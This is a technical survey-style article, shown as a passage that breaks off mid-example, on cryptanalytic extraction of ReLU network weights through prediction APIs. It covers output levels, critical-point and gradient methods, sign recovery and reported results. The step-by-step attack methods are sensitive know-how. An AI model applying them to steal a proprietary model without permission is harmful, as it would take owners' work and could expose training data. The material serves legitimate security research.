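# Cryptanalytic extraction of neural network weights and its dependence on output precision

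## What does it mean to extract a network's weights, and what can an attacker see?

A neural network is a mathematical function. Training sets its many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. The trained network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Many companies sell access to a network but keep its weights and biases secret. Customers send inputs and receive outputs, and model extraction is the attempt to copy the network using only that exchange. In cryptanalytic extraction, its most exacting form, the attacker chooses inputs whose outputs form equations that can be solved for the weights, using techniques derived partly from codebreaking. Its success depends heavily on how much numerical output the service returns.

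Owners have reasons to keep weights secret beyond the cost of training. A thief with a copy avoids paying for each query, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, and a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can work out offline which messages will pass it. Weights can also expose training data. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cite earlier work that reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model.

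### ReLU networks and their kinks

The attacks aim mainly at networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a number z and returns max(0, z), so positive numbers pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Each neuron in a ReLU network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies this function. With the weights of a layer in a matrix A and its biases in a vector b, a network with two hidden layers computes

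h₁ = max(0, A₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, A₂h₁ + b₂)

f(x) = A₃h₂ + b₃

where the maximum acts on each entry separately. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier the entries of f(x) are the logits, one raw score per class, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer.

A neuron is active when its weighted sum (bias included) is positive and inactive when it is negative. Take a set of inputs on which no neuron switches. Each ReLU then does nothing more than multiply by a fixed 1 or 0, and the network becomes

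f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

with D₁ and D₂ constant diagonal matrices of ones and zeros. Multiplied out, this is a constant matrix times x plus a constant vector, which is to say an affine function. Such a set of inputs is a linear region. At its edge some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero; an input of that kind is a critical point of the neuron. Beyond it one diagonal entry flips and the slope generally changes. The output does not jump, because the neuron contributes zero at the moment it switches, so the graph of the function has a kink.

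The network f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) + 3 has one input and one neuron. It returns 3 when x is below 1 and 2x + 1 when x is above 1. The position of the kink gives the ratio of the neuron's bias to its weight, and the change in slope, 2, is the product of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Roughly, everything an attacker learns from exact outputs comes from facts like these.

With more inputs, the critical points of a first-layer neuron fill a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with the equation a·x + b = 0, where a is the vector of the neuron's weights. A neuron in a later layer receives inputs that already have kinks, so its critical hyperplane bends where it crosses those of earlier neurons. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, under a technical condition and except for a measure-zero set of networks, the hyperplane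 bends at every such crossing and nowhere else. Therefore, when two critical hyperplanes cross and one bends, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron.

### Different weights, same function

No amount of querying singles out one set of weights, because many sets compute the same function. Reordering the neurons of a layer changes nothing, provided their connections move with them:

2·max(0, x − 1) + 5·max(0, x + 4) = 5·max(0, x + 4) + 2·max(0, x − 1).

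Nor does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c while dividing its outgoing weights by c. With c = 3,

2·max(0, x − 1) = (2/3)·max(0, 3x − 3).

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d free positive scaling factors for a layer of d neurons. Every choice of ordering and factors gives a network that computes the same function, so the attacker needs to recover only one of them.

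A negative factor changes the function. With c = −1 the example network becomes −2·max(0, 1 − x) + 3. The kink stays at x = 1, but the neuron is now active to the left of it, and at x = 2 the function returns 3 instead of 5. The sign therefore matters, but it is awkward to find. With an outgoing weight of 2, both max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x) raise the slope by 2 at the kink, so measuring the kink alone cannot distinguish them. Attacks therefore usually have two steps. The first finds each neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to an unknown multiplier that may be negative. The second, sign recovery, determines which side of its critical hyperplane the neuron is active on.

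For some networks, reordering neurons and positively rescaling their weights are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) constructs such a network for every architecture with a single output and layers that never widen from input to output. Other networks allow more changes. A neuron that no input activates can have almost any weights. Rolnick and Körding give a subtler case, in which a neuron is inactive whenever a certain neuron in the previous layer is active, so a small change to the weight between them does not affect any output. They showed that networks with such extra freedom form a set of positive measure, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that networks without it do too. Neither kind is a negligible exception, so an attack that misses a few weights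 has not necessarily failed.

### Recovery and imitation

Since the weights themselves are only partly determined, the usual measure of success compares functions. Carlini and colleagues call two networks f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from S.

Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the share of inputs in S on which the error may exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the outputs agree to within a thousandth on at least 99% of S. With δ = 0, no inputs may exceed the tolerated error, and (0, 0) means perfect agreement on S. Two networks that agree on every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 may still differ outside that range, so the choice of S also matters.

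An attacker can also train a new network on the victim's answers to many inputs, without solving equations for the weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals for such a copy. A high-accuracy copy does the task well, a high-fidelity copy reproduces the victim's answers, including its mistakes, and a functionally equivalent copy agrees with the victim on every input. If accuracy is the only goal, imitation takes few queries. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, 250 queries produced a copy with 95.82% accuracy, compared with the victim's 97.36%, although the attacker also had the victim's training images without their labels.

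Fidelity is harder to achieve. The same researchers trained imitations of a clothing-image classifier, giving the attacker the victim's training data, starting weights and order of training examples. The only remaining difference came from small irregularities in graphics-processor arithmetic. Imitation and victim agreed on 93.7% of test images and on 65.7% of random inputs. These figures come from one small dataset, but the cause is general. Training amplifies tiny differences, and the victim's outputs on a finite set of inputs do not determine its outputs on others. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, likewise warn that agreement in predictions does not identify a network's parameters.

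Direct recovery also has limits. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with 3k hidden neurons that return zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. Finding an input with a nonzero output takes on the order of pᵏ queries. For 8-bit pixels and 30 neurons, that is 2⁸⁰ queries, which is infeasible. They also proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. Any efficient attack must therefore assume that the victim is not built like these constructed networks, which seems reasonable for networks trained in the ordinary way.

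### Five levels of output

According to *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), the difficulty of extraction depends on the victim network's design and on the attack scenario, which covers what the attacker can see. The literature takes its five levels of output from Jagielski and colleagues. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, numbers them S1 to S5. The last column shows the output at each level for an image whose logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for horse.

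| Level | What the service returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Top label only (the hard label) | cat |
| S2 | Top label and its probability | cat 0.7054 |
| S3 | The k likeliest labels with their probabilities | for k = 2: cat 0.7054, dog 0.2595 |
| S4 | All probabilities | cat 0.7054, dog 0.2595, horse 0.0351 |
| S5 | Raw logits | 2, 1, −1 |

The probabilities come from the logits by the softmax formula. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

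pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Every class has the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides two probabilities, and

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

In the example, ln(0.7054 / 0.2595) = 1.000, which is the difference between the cat and dog logits. S4 with exact probabilities is therefore almost as useful to the attacker as S5. The attacker misses only a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The difference between two logits is also the output of a ReLU network with the same hidden layers, whose final weights are the difference between two rows of the original final weight matrix. An attack written for a single raw output can therefore run on this difference unchanged.

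The same holds at S3 for any two classes that both appear in the answer. At S2 it holds if there are only two classes, because the second probability is one minus the first. With three or more classes it generally does not hold, because ln(p / (1 − p)) for the top class equals its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits, which generally curves inside a linear region. At S1, a label from a two-class network carries one bit, and it stays the same as the input crosses a typical kink.

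### The standard assumptions

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their attack, and later work has mostly started from the same list. The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. The service accepts any real-valued input, including vectors that don't resemble real images. It returns the network's output without further processing, and it computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which carries about sixteen significant decimal digits. All activations are ReLUs, and in the networks they attacked, every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. They also assume that the network outputs a single number, but only for convenience.

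They considered only the ReLU, or at least some piecewise linear activation, essential and expected later work to remove the other conditions. The label-only attack of 2024 removes the need for numerical outputs but keeps the other conditions, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture. The need for high-precision arithmetic has been harder to remove. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the polynomial-time attacks rely on small or simple models with high precision, typically 64-bit, and so do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

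### Networks as ciphers

A comparison between ReLU networks and block ciphers has shaped the field. A block cipher scrambles a message in rounds that alternate a linear mixing step with a fixed, public nonlinear one, using a secret key along the way. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary chooses messages, sees their encryptions and tries to work out the key. A ReLU network has a similar structure, with secret linear layers between public ReLUs, and its weights take the place of the key. Carlini and colleagues argued that since cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and nobody designs neural networks to withstand them, it would be surprising if neural networks did.

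The analogy is imperfect, as the same authors say. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker can merely tell its output from random data, whereas extraction counts only if it recovers the parameters. A network also maps a large input to a small output, which makes it more like a message authentication code (a short keyed checksum), except that two inputs with the same output are normal in a classifier but would be a flaw in the checksum. The most important practical difference is that ciphers compute exactly, over finite sets of values, while networks compute with rounded real numbers. An attacker can therefore change a network's input slightly and measure a slope, which isn't possible with a cipher, but every measurement has an error, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

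### From Baum to 2020

Work on this problem began before ReLUs were popular, with learners that see only labels. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, proved that a learner who chooses its queries can learn networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time when those units output only 0 or 1. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes the central step. The learner takes two inputs with different labels, queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still differ, and repeats until it knows the point where the label changes to the desired precision. That point lies on some hidden unit's hyperplane, and enough points on the same hyperplane give its equation. In tests with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the method found at least 197 of the hyperplanes each time. Charles Fefferman's 1994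 paper *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* proves that, for networks with the smooth activation tanh and under generic conditions, perfect knowledge of the outputs determines the architecture and all the weights, up to reordering units and flipping signs. Sign flips can leave the output unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The proof, which Fefferman and Markel sketch in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extends the output function to complex numbers and recovers the network from the singularities of that function. It doesn't give a practical procedure for someone who has only a finite list of outputs.

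Commercial prediction services revived the question. Tramèr and colleagues observed in 2016 that for logistic regression, in effect a network with no hidden layer, the log-ratio of the two class probabilities is an affine function of the d inputs, so d + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for its d + 1 parameters. Extracting their own model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. With labels alone, attacks on some model types took up to 100 times more queries. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended extraction to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, assuming that the service also reveals gradients, the slopes of the output in each input direction. The difference between the gradients on either side of a kink is one neuron's weight vector times its outgoing weight, up to sign, and about h log h queries recover a network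 of h neurons. Jagielski and colleagues instead estimated the gradients from 64-bit logits. With about 1.2 million queries they copied a digit classifier of 100,000 parameters so closely that the labels differed on only 2 of 10,000 test images. Rolnick and Körding's theory covered networks of any depth, but in experiments they recovered only the first layer of networks with two to four layers and the second layer of two-layer ones. Both groups conceded that less exact outputs would stop their attacks; one cited noise, the other perturbed or withheld probabilities. The differential attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020 worked on deeper networks but still needed exact outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first functionally equivalent attack on ReLU networks that used only labels.

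## How do exact outputs reveal the weights layer by layer?

Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack recovers a ReLU network one layer at a time, starting at the input. The attacker finds critical points, measures how the slope of the output changes at each one, and solves for the weights that produce the change. Once the attacker knows a layer, they repeat the procedure on the shallower network that remains. Later attacks, including the one in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), follow the same order of steps.

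A network small enough to solve by hand shows most of the method:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4) + 10.

The attacker knows that it has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and wants the nine numbers in the formula.

### Searching a line for a kink

The attacker picks a line through the input space and studies the output along it. Carlini and colleagues use random lines, but the line x₂ = 1 gives tidier numbers here. On it,

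f(x₁, 1) = 3·max(0, 2x₁) − 2·max(0, x₁ + 5) + 10,

which has slope 0 up to x₁ = −5, slope −2 from there to x₁ = 0, and slope 4 beyond. Two queries close together give the slope at any point. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, there is a kink between them, so the attacker halves the interval and tries again. Each halving adds one bit of precision, which makes plain bisection expensive.

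A shortcut, improved from a search by Jagielski and colleagues, extends the straight pieces from both ends of the interval until they meet. At x₁ = −3 the output is 6 and the slope is −2; at x₁ = 2 the output is 8 and the slope is 4. The pieces therefore lie on the lines −2x₁ and 4x₁, which meet at x₁ = 0, where both equal 0. One more query gives f(0, 1) = 0, as predicted, so the attacker accepts (0, 1) as a critical point. If the value had been different, the interval would have contained more than one kink, and the attacker would have gone back to halving it.

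The check can wrongly pass, as it does on the longer interval from −10 to 10. The end pieces there lie on the constant 10 and the line 4x₁, which meet at x₁ = 2.5 at height 10. The true output at (2.5, 1) is also 10, so the check passes even though there is no kink at that point, and the shortcut misses both real kinks. This happens because two neurons bend the output in opposite directions. Carlini and colleagues call such cases pathological and write that they do not occur in practice. An attacker would catch this error at the next step, because the gradient is the same on both sides of the false kink.

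### Subtracting the gradients

At (0, 1) the first neuron's weighted sum is 0 and the second's is 5. On the side where the first neuron is inactive, only the second contributes to the gradient, which is (−2, −2). On the other side the gradient is (4, −5). The second neuron contributes the same amount on both sides, so it cancels in the difference:

(4, −5) − (−2, −2) = (6, −3) = 3·(2, −1).

This is the first neuron's weight vector times its outgoing weight. The attacker sees only the product, (6, −3), and cannot separate the 3 from the (2, −1), but dividing by the first entry cancels the unknown factor and gives (1, −½). The bias follows from the position of the kink, since the weighted sum is zero there: 1·0 − ½·1 + b = 0, so b = ½. The neuron's signature is therefore (1, −½) with bias ½, which is the true neuron, (2, −1) with bias 1, divided by 2. At the other kink, (−5, 1), the gradients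 are (0, 0) and (−2, −2), and the same steps give (1, 1) with bias 4.

The cancellation works for first-layer neurons in a network of any depth. Close to a critical point no other neuron switches, so all the later layers together act as one fixed affine map. They multiply every entry of the neuron's weight vector by the same constant, and the constant drops out of the ratios. If the network returns several outputs, each has its own gradient difference, and all of them are multiples of the same weight vector. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, write this as a matrix of rank one,

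J₁ − J₂ = c·rᵀ,

where J₁ and J₂ hold the gradients of all the outputs on the two sides, r is the weight vector up to scale, and c lists the neuron's effect on each output. Combining the rows averages out some of the numerical error at no cost in queries, because every answer already contains all the outputs.

Measuring the two gradients separately would take two step sizes, one to move off the kink and a much smaller one to estimate the slope there. Very small steps are harmful in floating-point arithmetic. The two outputs then agree in most of their digits, and subtraction leaves only the last, unreliable ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore step the same distance both ways from the critical point x* and combine three outputs:

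D(v) = f(x* + v) + f(x* − v) − 2f(x*).

If no other neuron switches along the way, D(v) equals a constant times |a·v|, where a is the neuron's weight vector. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for every layer. In the example, steps of length one are short enough that no other neuron switches. For v = (1, 0), D = 4 + 2 − 0 = 6, and for v = (0, 1), D = −2 + 5 − 0 = 3.

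A measurement along (1, 1) reveals that the two weights have opposite signs, which the absolute value had hidden. If the signs agreed, the two effects would add up to 9, but D = −1 + 4 − 0 = 3, which is 6 − 3. The ratio of the weights is therefore −½. One such test per weight fixes all the signs relative to the first, leaving one unknown sign per neuron.

### The missing sign, and peeling off the layer

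As in the one-input example, the kink alone does not determine that last sign, because two explanations fit the same gradients on both sides. In one, the rest of the network has gradient (−2, −2) and the neuron adds (6, −3) where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is positive. In the other, the rest of the network has gradient (4, −5) and the neuron adds (−6, 3) where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is negative.

To decide the sign, the attacker moves the input so that only this neuron's weighted sum changes. A step from (0, 1) in the direction (1, −1) leaves x₁ + x₂ + 4 at 5. One step forward gives f(1, 0) = 9, and one step back gives f(−1, 2) = 0, the same as at the kink. The output changes only on the neuron's active side, so the neuron must be active towards (1, 0). The recovered signature is positive there, so its sign is right. If it were negative, the attacker would multiply the weights and bias by −1.

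With both signs settled, the attacker can compute the hidden layer for any input as

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − ½x₂ + ½) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4).

Only the affine function f = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c remains, and three outputs already obtained determine it. At (−5, 1) both hidden values are 0 and the output is 10, so c = 10. At (0, 1) the hidden values are 0 and 5 and the output is 0, so v₂ = −2. At (1, 0) they are 1.5 and 5 and the output is 9, so v₁ = 6. The recovered network has 6·max(0, x₁ − ½x₂ + ½) where the original has 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), and these are equal.

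### Which layer does a kink belong to?

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that essentially the same procedure had appeared before for networks with one hidden layer. Their new work was extending it to deeper networks. In the conference slides, Carlini (2020) names two main difficulties: floating-point precision is limited, and the attacker cannot produce every combination of hidden values.

A random line through a deep network also crosses kinks from every layer, and nothing in the output labels them. A small network that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration helps here. It has two inputs and three first-layer neurons:

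h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 2)

h₃ = max(0, ½x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)

One second-layer neuron has the weighted sum 2h₁ − 4h₂ − h₃ − 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. The gradient changes as follows at three of the neuron's critical points.

| Critical point | Active first-layer neurons | Change of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (2, 2) |
| (4, 0) | 1 and 2 | (−2, 6) |
| (−10/3, 5) | 1 and 3 | (1.5, 0) |

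This neuron gives a different direction at each of the three points because its critical hyperplane bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's hyperplane is flat, so it would have given the same direction at all three. The attacker therefore runs the first-layer recovery at every critical point, keeps the directions that appear repeatedly, and discards those that appear only once. If the network has N neurons and the search finds critical points for each about equally often, a sample much larger than N log N should contain at least two for every neuron.

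Liu and colleagues showed that a deeper neuron can give the same direction twice, which Carlini and colleagues had thought exceedingly unlikely. In the example, the points (4, 0) and (5.5, 0.5) lie on the same flat piece of the second-layer neuron's hyperplane, and both give (−2, 6). Two critical points of a deeper neuron look consistent if, in every layer from the one under attack up to that neuron, the same neurons are active at both points. Wide layers make this rare. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth layer with 100,000 critical points and obtained 189 groups of more than two matching points, only three of which came from other layers. False groups like these are a real obstacle in narrow networks.

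### Solving through the layers already known

Suppose the attacker has the first layer, signs included, and turns to the second. It is no longer possible to change one input of the layer at a time, since the attacker controls only x₁ and x₂. But the effect of x₁ and x₂ on the first layer is now known. Near (4, 0), a small move v changes h₁ by (1, 1)·v and h₂ by (1, −1)·v, while h₃ stays at zero. The second-layer neuron's weights w₁ and w₂ must therefore satisfy

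w₁·(1, 1) + w₂·(1, −1) = (−2, 6),

so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −4. In a larger network the attacker measures D along many random directions v₁, v₂, …, settles the relative signs as before, and solves the equations

(Γvₘ)·w = yₘ

by least squares. Here Γ is the matrix that turns a small input change into the change in the previous layer's outputs, and yₘ is the measurement for direction vₘ with its relative sign.

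The third weight is still unknown because h₃ is zero near (4, 0), so its weight has no effect there. On average about half of a layer's inputs are zero, and in general there is no critical point where all of them are positive, so the attacker combines several incomplete rows. At (−10/3, 5), where h₁ and h₃ are active, the same calculation gives w₁ = 2 and w₃ = −1. Merging (2, −4, ?) with (2, ?, −1) gives the full row (2, −4, −1). At the critical point (4, 0), h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2, so 2·5 − 4·2 + b = 0 and the bias is b = −2.

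In practice, partial rows come with different unknown multipliers, so the attacker must first rescale them to agree on the entries they share. Any two rows can be scaled to match in one entry, but if several entries match at once, the two critical points very probably belong to the same neuron. Merging therefore also sorts the points by neuron. To allow for numerical error, Carlini and colleagues link two partial rows if they agree to within 10⁻⁵ on more than log d₀ entries, where d₀ is the number of network inputs, and treat each connected group as one neuron. They also stopped dividing every row by its first entry, because if that weight is close to zero, its relative error is large and division spreads the error to all the others. Their program instead divides by the most reliable entry of each group.

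This step can't always determine the weights uniquely. The toy network has two inputs, so a critical point provides at most two independent equations, which is too few to solve for the three unknown weights where all three first-layer neurons are active. Networks with many inputs have the same problem in deeper layers, because an early layer with few active neurons limits the number of independent equations for every later layer. In a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), Liu and colleagues found that the original method had a unique solution at only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points.

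### Following a hyperplane round its bends

Random search often leaves entries missing from a row of the weight matrix, because some neuron in the previous layer is inactive at every critical point found so far. To recover them, the attacker follows the target neuron's hyperplane to a place where the previous-layer neuron is active. Starting from a known critical point, the attacker moves along the hyperplane until a neuron in an already extracted layer switches. The attacker can compute the distance to this point from the extracted weights, without queries. The hyperplane bends there, and the attacker has to find where it continues.

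To follow the target neuron's hyperplane past a bend, Carlini and colleagues trace a small square around the bend and look for kinks on its perimeter. There should be four, two from the neuron that caused the bend and two from the target. They enlarge the square until a fifth kink appears, discard the kinks of the neuron they already know, and continue from the target's kink on the largest usable square. With hundreds of input dimensions, there are also hundreds of directions along the hyperplane. Choosing at random would eventually reach every neuron, but the attacker saves several orders of magnitude in queries by trying 1,000 random directions on the extracted layers and taking the one that brings a missing neuron closest to switching.

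A related test helps identify which layer a kink comes from. If the kink comes from a neuron in the next unknown layer, its hyperplane stays flat until an already extracted neuron switches on or off. If the hyperplane bends before then, an unknown neuron must have caused the bend, so the kink comes from a deeper layer.

### Guessing the signs

The sign test in the first example worked because two inputs are enough to move two neurons independently. In deeper layers, the attacker has to find an input that produces chosen hidden values, and all the values passed between layers must be zero or positive because they are ReLU outputs. This requires that no layer be wider than the one before, though that does not guarantee success. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) say each layer must be roughly half as wide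 as the one before, to make up for the half of the neurons that are inactive. The attacker can check whether a network qualifies without querying it, by trying to compute the necessary inputs from the layers already extracted.

Carlini and colleagues concede that almost all interesting networks are expansive, meaning some layer has more neurons than inputs. They try every combination of signs for these networks. A layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ combinations, and the attacker needs a way to recognise the right one.

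For the last hidden layer this is simple. Only an affine layer follows, so the attacker computes the hidden values under each guess and checks by least squares whether any affine function of them reproduces the known outputs. For an earlier layer, a similar check uses many critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. At each of these points that neuron's weighted sum is zero. Under the right guess, therefore, one set of weights w and one bias b satisfy

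w·h + b = 0

at every point, where h is the vector of hidden values computed under the guess. Under a wrong guess there is almost certainly no such w, apart from zero. The points must be varied enough that each neuron in the layer is active at some and inactive at others. If a neuron were inactive at all of them, both guesses for its sign would pass, because w could simply give it no weight. Following the next neuron's hyperplane round its bends supplies a suitable collection.

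The number of queries grows only linearly with the width of the layer, because the attacker reuses the same points for every guess, but the computation doubles with each added neuron. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives times for the second hidden layer of small networks on a laptop processor: 194 seconds for 20 neurons, about 1.3 × 10⁵ seconds (a day and a half) for 25, and about 5.4 × 10⁶ seconds (two months) for 30. A layer of 256 neurons would need 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which is infeasible. The attacker must settle every sign before going on, because one wrong sign in a layer makes weight recovery fail in the next. This exponential search limited the 2020 attack to small networks until Canales-Martínez and colleagues found sign-recovery methods that run in polynomial time.

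### Keeping the error from growing

In exact arithmetic, these steps would recover a perfectly equivalent network. With 64-bit numbers, the differences between nearby outputs determine the first layer's weights to about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. The attacker uses those weights to calculate the hidden values on which the second layer's equations depend, so the error grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer. By the third, the calculated hidden values can be so far from the real ones that the attack fails completely.

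The attacker can reduce errors in the extracted weights by measuring the positions of critical points instead of slopes. The attacker starts with an approximate row of weights for a neuron and uses the extracted layers to predict many inputs at which the neuron should be critical. Because the row is slightly wrong, the true critical points lie slightly away from these predictions, and a short search around each prediction finds them. The neuron's weighted sum must be zero at every true critical point, so enough of these points give equations that determine the row much more accurately.

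Distant critical points make small errors in the recovered weights far easier to detect and correct. Suppose noisy measurements of the first example gave (1, −0.501) with bias 0.5 instead of (1, −0.5). On the line x₂ = 101, this predicts a kink at x₁ = 0.501·101 − 0.5 = 50.101, but a search finds it at x₁ = 50. The error of 0.001 in the weight produces an error of 0.101 in the predicted position. Together with the original critical point (0, 1), the corrected point (50, 101) gives a weight ratio of −50/100, or exactly −0.5.

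Sometimes the short search lands on another neuron's kink, and one wrong point can ruin a least-squares fit. Carlini and colleagues make the search range so small that about half the attempts find nothing, because narrowing it removes wrong hits faster than right ones. They also use a fitting method that tolerates outliers, and they keep the old row if the new one is no better. Relative error falls from about 2⁻¹⁵ (3 in 100,000) to 2⁻³⁵ (3 in 100 billion) or less.

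Later researchers disagree about how necessary the refinement step is. Foerster and colleagues found that it took 26% to 82% of the weight-recovery time in ten networks trained on random data, and up to 33 times as long as the rest of weight recovery in MNIST networks. They found that an attacker content with 32-bit precision could skip it or run it in parallel with the attack on the next layer. Liu and colleagues, who worked with eight hidden layers, kept a refinement step and still named floating-point error as the main limit on their complete attack. The two findings are compatible if refinement matters more as depth increases, as the growth of error from layer to layer would suggest.

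### What the attack achieved

The next table gives the results Carlini and colleagues reported. An architecture written 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The parameter counts exclude biases. The output error is an upper bound over the whole test region, so it corresponds to δ = 0.

| Architecture | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
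|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2¹⁹·² | 2⁻²⁷·⁴ | 2⁻³⁰·² |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2²¹·⁵ | 2⁻²⁴·⁷ | 2⁻²⁹·⁴ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2¹⁶·⁰ | 2⁻³⁸·⁰ | 2⁻³⁶ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2¹⁷·¹ | 2⁻³⁸·⁷ | 2⁻³⁷ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2¹⁷·⁸ | 2⁻²³·⁴ | 2⁻²⁷·¹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2¹⁸·⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴ | 2⁻³⁹·⁷ |

(For 10-20-20-1 the original table has 420 parameters, but the layer sizes give 620.)

Extracting the largest network, with 100,480 parameters, took about three million queries, or 30 per parameter, and less than an hour. The copy's outputs differ from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. For the same architecture, the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues had a worst-case error of about 34.

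Carlini and colleagues summarise their attack as 2²⁰ times more precise than earlier ones with 100 times fewer queries, but the saving in queries applies only to networks with two hidden layers. For those networks, they compare it with Rolnick and Körding's method, which used 2²² queries on the 10-10-10-1 network and failed on 10-20-20-1 in ten attempts of 2²⁵ queries. On networks with one hidden layer, the new attack improved only precision and used two to two and a half times as many queries as the earlier attack on such networks.

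The error figures are well supported. Carlini and colleagues calculated an upper bound by comparing the original and extracted weights and following the differences through the layers. They also compared the networks' outputs on a billion random inputs. In some cases the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ even though their program could not match up the weights. They suspected that ReLU networks have symmetries besides reordering and rescaling, and some of these networks do.

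The choice of networks is a weaker point. None has more than three hidden layers, those with two or three have at most 40 neurons in each, and only 10-20-20-1 has a layer wider than its input. The 2020 abstract describes the 100,480-parameter network as trained on MNIST, but Foerster and colleagues write that all the 2020 tests used networks trained on random data. The difference matters because networks trained on real images proved harder to extract. Recovering the second layer's weights in a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took Foerster and colleagues 135 seconds on average after training on random data and 4,650 seconds after training on MNIST with the same training seed. They attribute this to rarely active neurons in the image-trained networks, because it is hard to find inputs that switch these neurons between inactive and active.

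Carlini and colleagues concluded that secure inference does not keep a network's weights safe. In this family of cryptographic protocols, a customer gets the network's answer without revealing the input to the owner or learning the weights directly. The protocols hide everything except the answers, but the attack needs only those. The researchers tested no defences, but they expected that detecting the attack, adding noise to the computation or returning only the top label would each easily defeat this form of the attack.

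## How are neuron signs found, and how deep have exact-output attacks gone?

The 2020 attack may need 2ⁿ guesses for a layer of n neurons because it checks all the signs together, and a failed check does not show which neuron's sign is wrong. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three polynomial-time methods that all start from signatures the attacker already has.

### Solving for a whole layer at once

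The first method works out which neurons are inactive at some input x. When the attacker takes a small step Δ from x, the weighted sums in the layer under attack change by amounts y₁, …, yₙ, which the attacker can compute from the known layers and the signatures. If no neuron switches along the way, the output changes by

f(x + Δ) − f(x) = c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ,

where cⱼ is the effect of neuron j on the output. An inactive neuron passes nothing on, so its coefficient is exactly zero. With n independent steps the attacker has n equations and can solve for all the coefficients. A neuron with a zero coefficient must have a negative weighted sum at x. If its signature gives a positive one, the attacker reverses the signature.

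Take again the small network

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4) + 10,

whose signatures are (1, −½) with bias ½ and (1, 1) with bias 4. At (−2, 1) the output is 4. The step (1, 0) raises both weighted sums by 1 and changes the output by −2. The step (0, 1) changes the sums by −½ and 1, and the output again by −2. Hence

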